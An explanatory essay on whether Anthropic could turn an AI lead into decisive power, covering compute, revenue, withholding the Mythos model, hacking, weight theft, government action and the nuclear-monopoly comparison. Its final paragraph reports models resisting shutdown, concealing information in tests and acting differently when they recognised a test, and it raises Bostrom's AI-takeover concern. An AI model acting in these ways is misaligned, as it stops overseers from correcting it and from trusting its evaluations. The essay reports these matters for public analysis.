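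Anthropic has shown that a leading company can attract the money for a great deal of compute. It has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, and many of the payments run until 2045. But Anthropic does not control the supply of compute. Google, Meta and SpaceX have huge data centers of their own, and Anthropic depends on Google and Amazon for many of its chips.

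Better software could in theory make up for having a small share of the world's chips. A company with 15% of the world's AI compute would do 26% of the world's effective AI work if it got twice as much out of each chip as everyone else, and 64% if it got ten times as much. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the real difference is. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help, but Anthropic redacted them, among other material, from METR's report.

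The leader must choose whether to sell its best model or keep it private. Selling brings in money, but it gives rivals a better tool for their own research and answers they can imitate. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Dario Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. His comment suggests that a lead has little commercial value while the model stays private, although Anthropic could still use Mythos in its research.

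Commercial success is also far from domination. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about 0.04% of the world's economic output in that period. According to Observer, its revenue in the latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. No company can grow that fast for many years, but even a few more such years would make Anthropic extraordinarily rich. Its customers could still switch to a competitor, and its wealth would depend on courts and governments that enforce its contracts.

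Using AI directly to overpower others, through hacking, persuasion or new weapons, is much more speculative. Hacking is the least speculative of these, since Anthropic limited the release of Mythos over its hacking ability. But a successful break-in doesn't give the attacker lasting control of a country or a rival. Defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws, and the leader's competitors are only months behind. An attacker would have to disable many opponents at nearly the same time, before they could disconnect their systems or retaliate.

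Theft could end a lead much faster than ordinary competition. A rival that copied the leader's model weights would have the leader's capability that day, closing the 15-month gap in the earlier example without paying for the training. It could also use the model to speed up its own research. But it would still need chips to run the model and would lack some of the leader's tacit knowledge, so the gap might open again.

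This danger was one reason Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't verify how much the delay set the company back.

Governments can interfere with AI companies. American export controls restrict who gets chips, and NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that the US Department of War has labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company is fighting. A state that feared a company's power could go further and cut off its chips, take over its data centers or arrest its leaders. No AI company has these physical powers. A government might instead work with the company, and the advantage would then belong largely to the state.

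A government might not notice such a lead in time. If most of the acceleration happens in unreleased models, officials may know only what the developer tells them. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the unredacted METR report. Embedded evaluators would also help if they can pass on what they find.

Rivals would also respond. They already hire one another's researchers, copy published ideas and train on stronger models' answers. A rival that feared permanent defeat would have reason to do much more. It could pool its chips with other companies, take greater risks with safety or ask its government to act against the leader. A leader that hid its progress might avoid some of these reactions, but it would give up the revenue from its best models.

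The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which Bostrom discussed, is a fairly close historical comparison. The United States did not use it to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and conquest would have required terrible sacrifices, but its leaders and citizens also had moral objections and other goals. Bostrom warned that an AI might have none of these inhibitions. The people in charge of a company might also have fewer of them than a democratic government, because they answer to fewer people. Amodei and his six co-founders were to control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters at Anthropic, although a separate trust elects most of the board. Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg also hold majorities of the votes at their companies.

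A company could exploit a decisive lead only if it controlled its own AI. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that its models had tried to resist shutdown and had concealed information in tests, and that some had behaved differently when they seemed to recognize a test. Anthropic also expects that parts of the research process may become harder for people to understand and control as AI does more of the work. Bostrom's main fear was that a system would gain the decisive advantage for itself, whichever company had built it.
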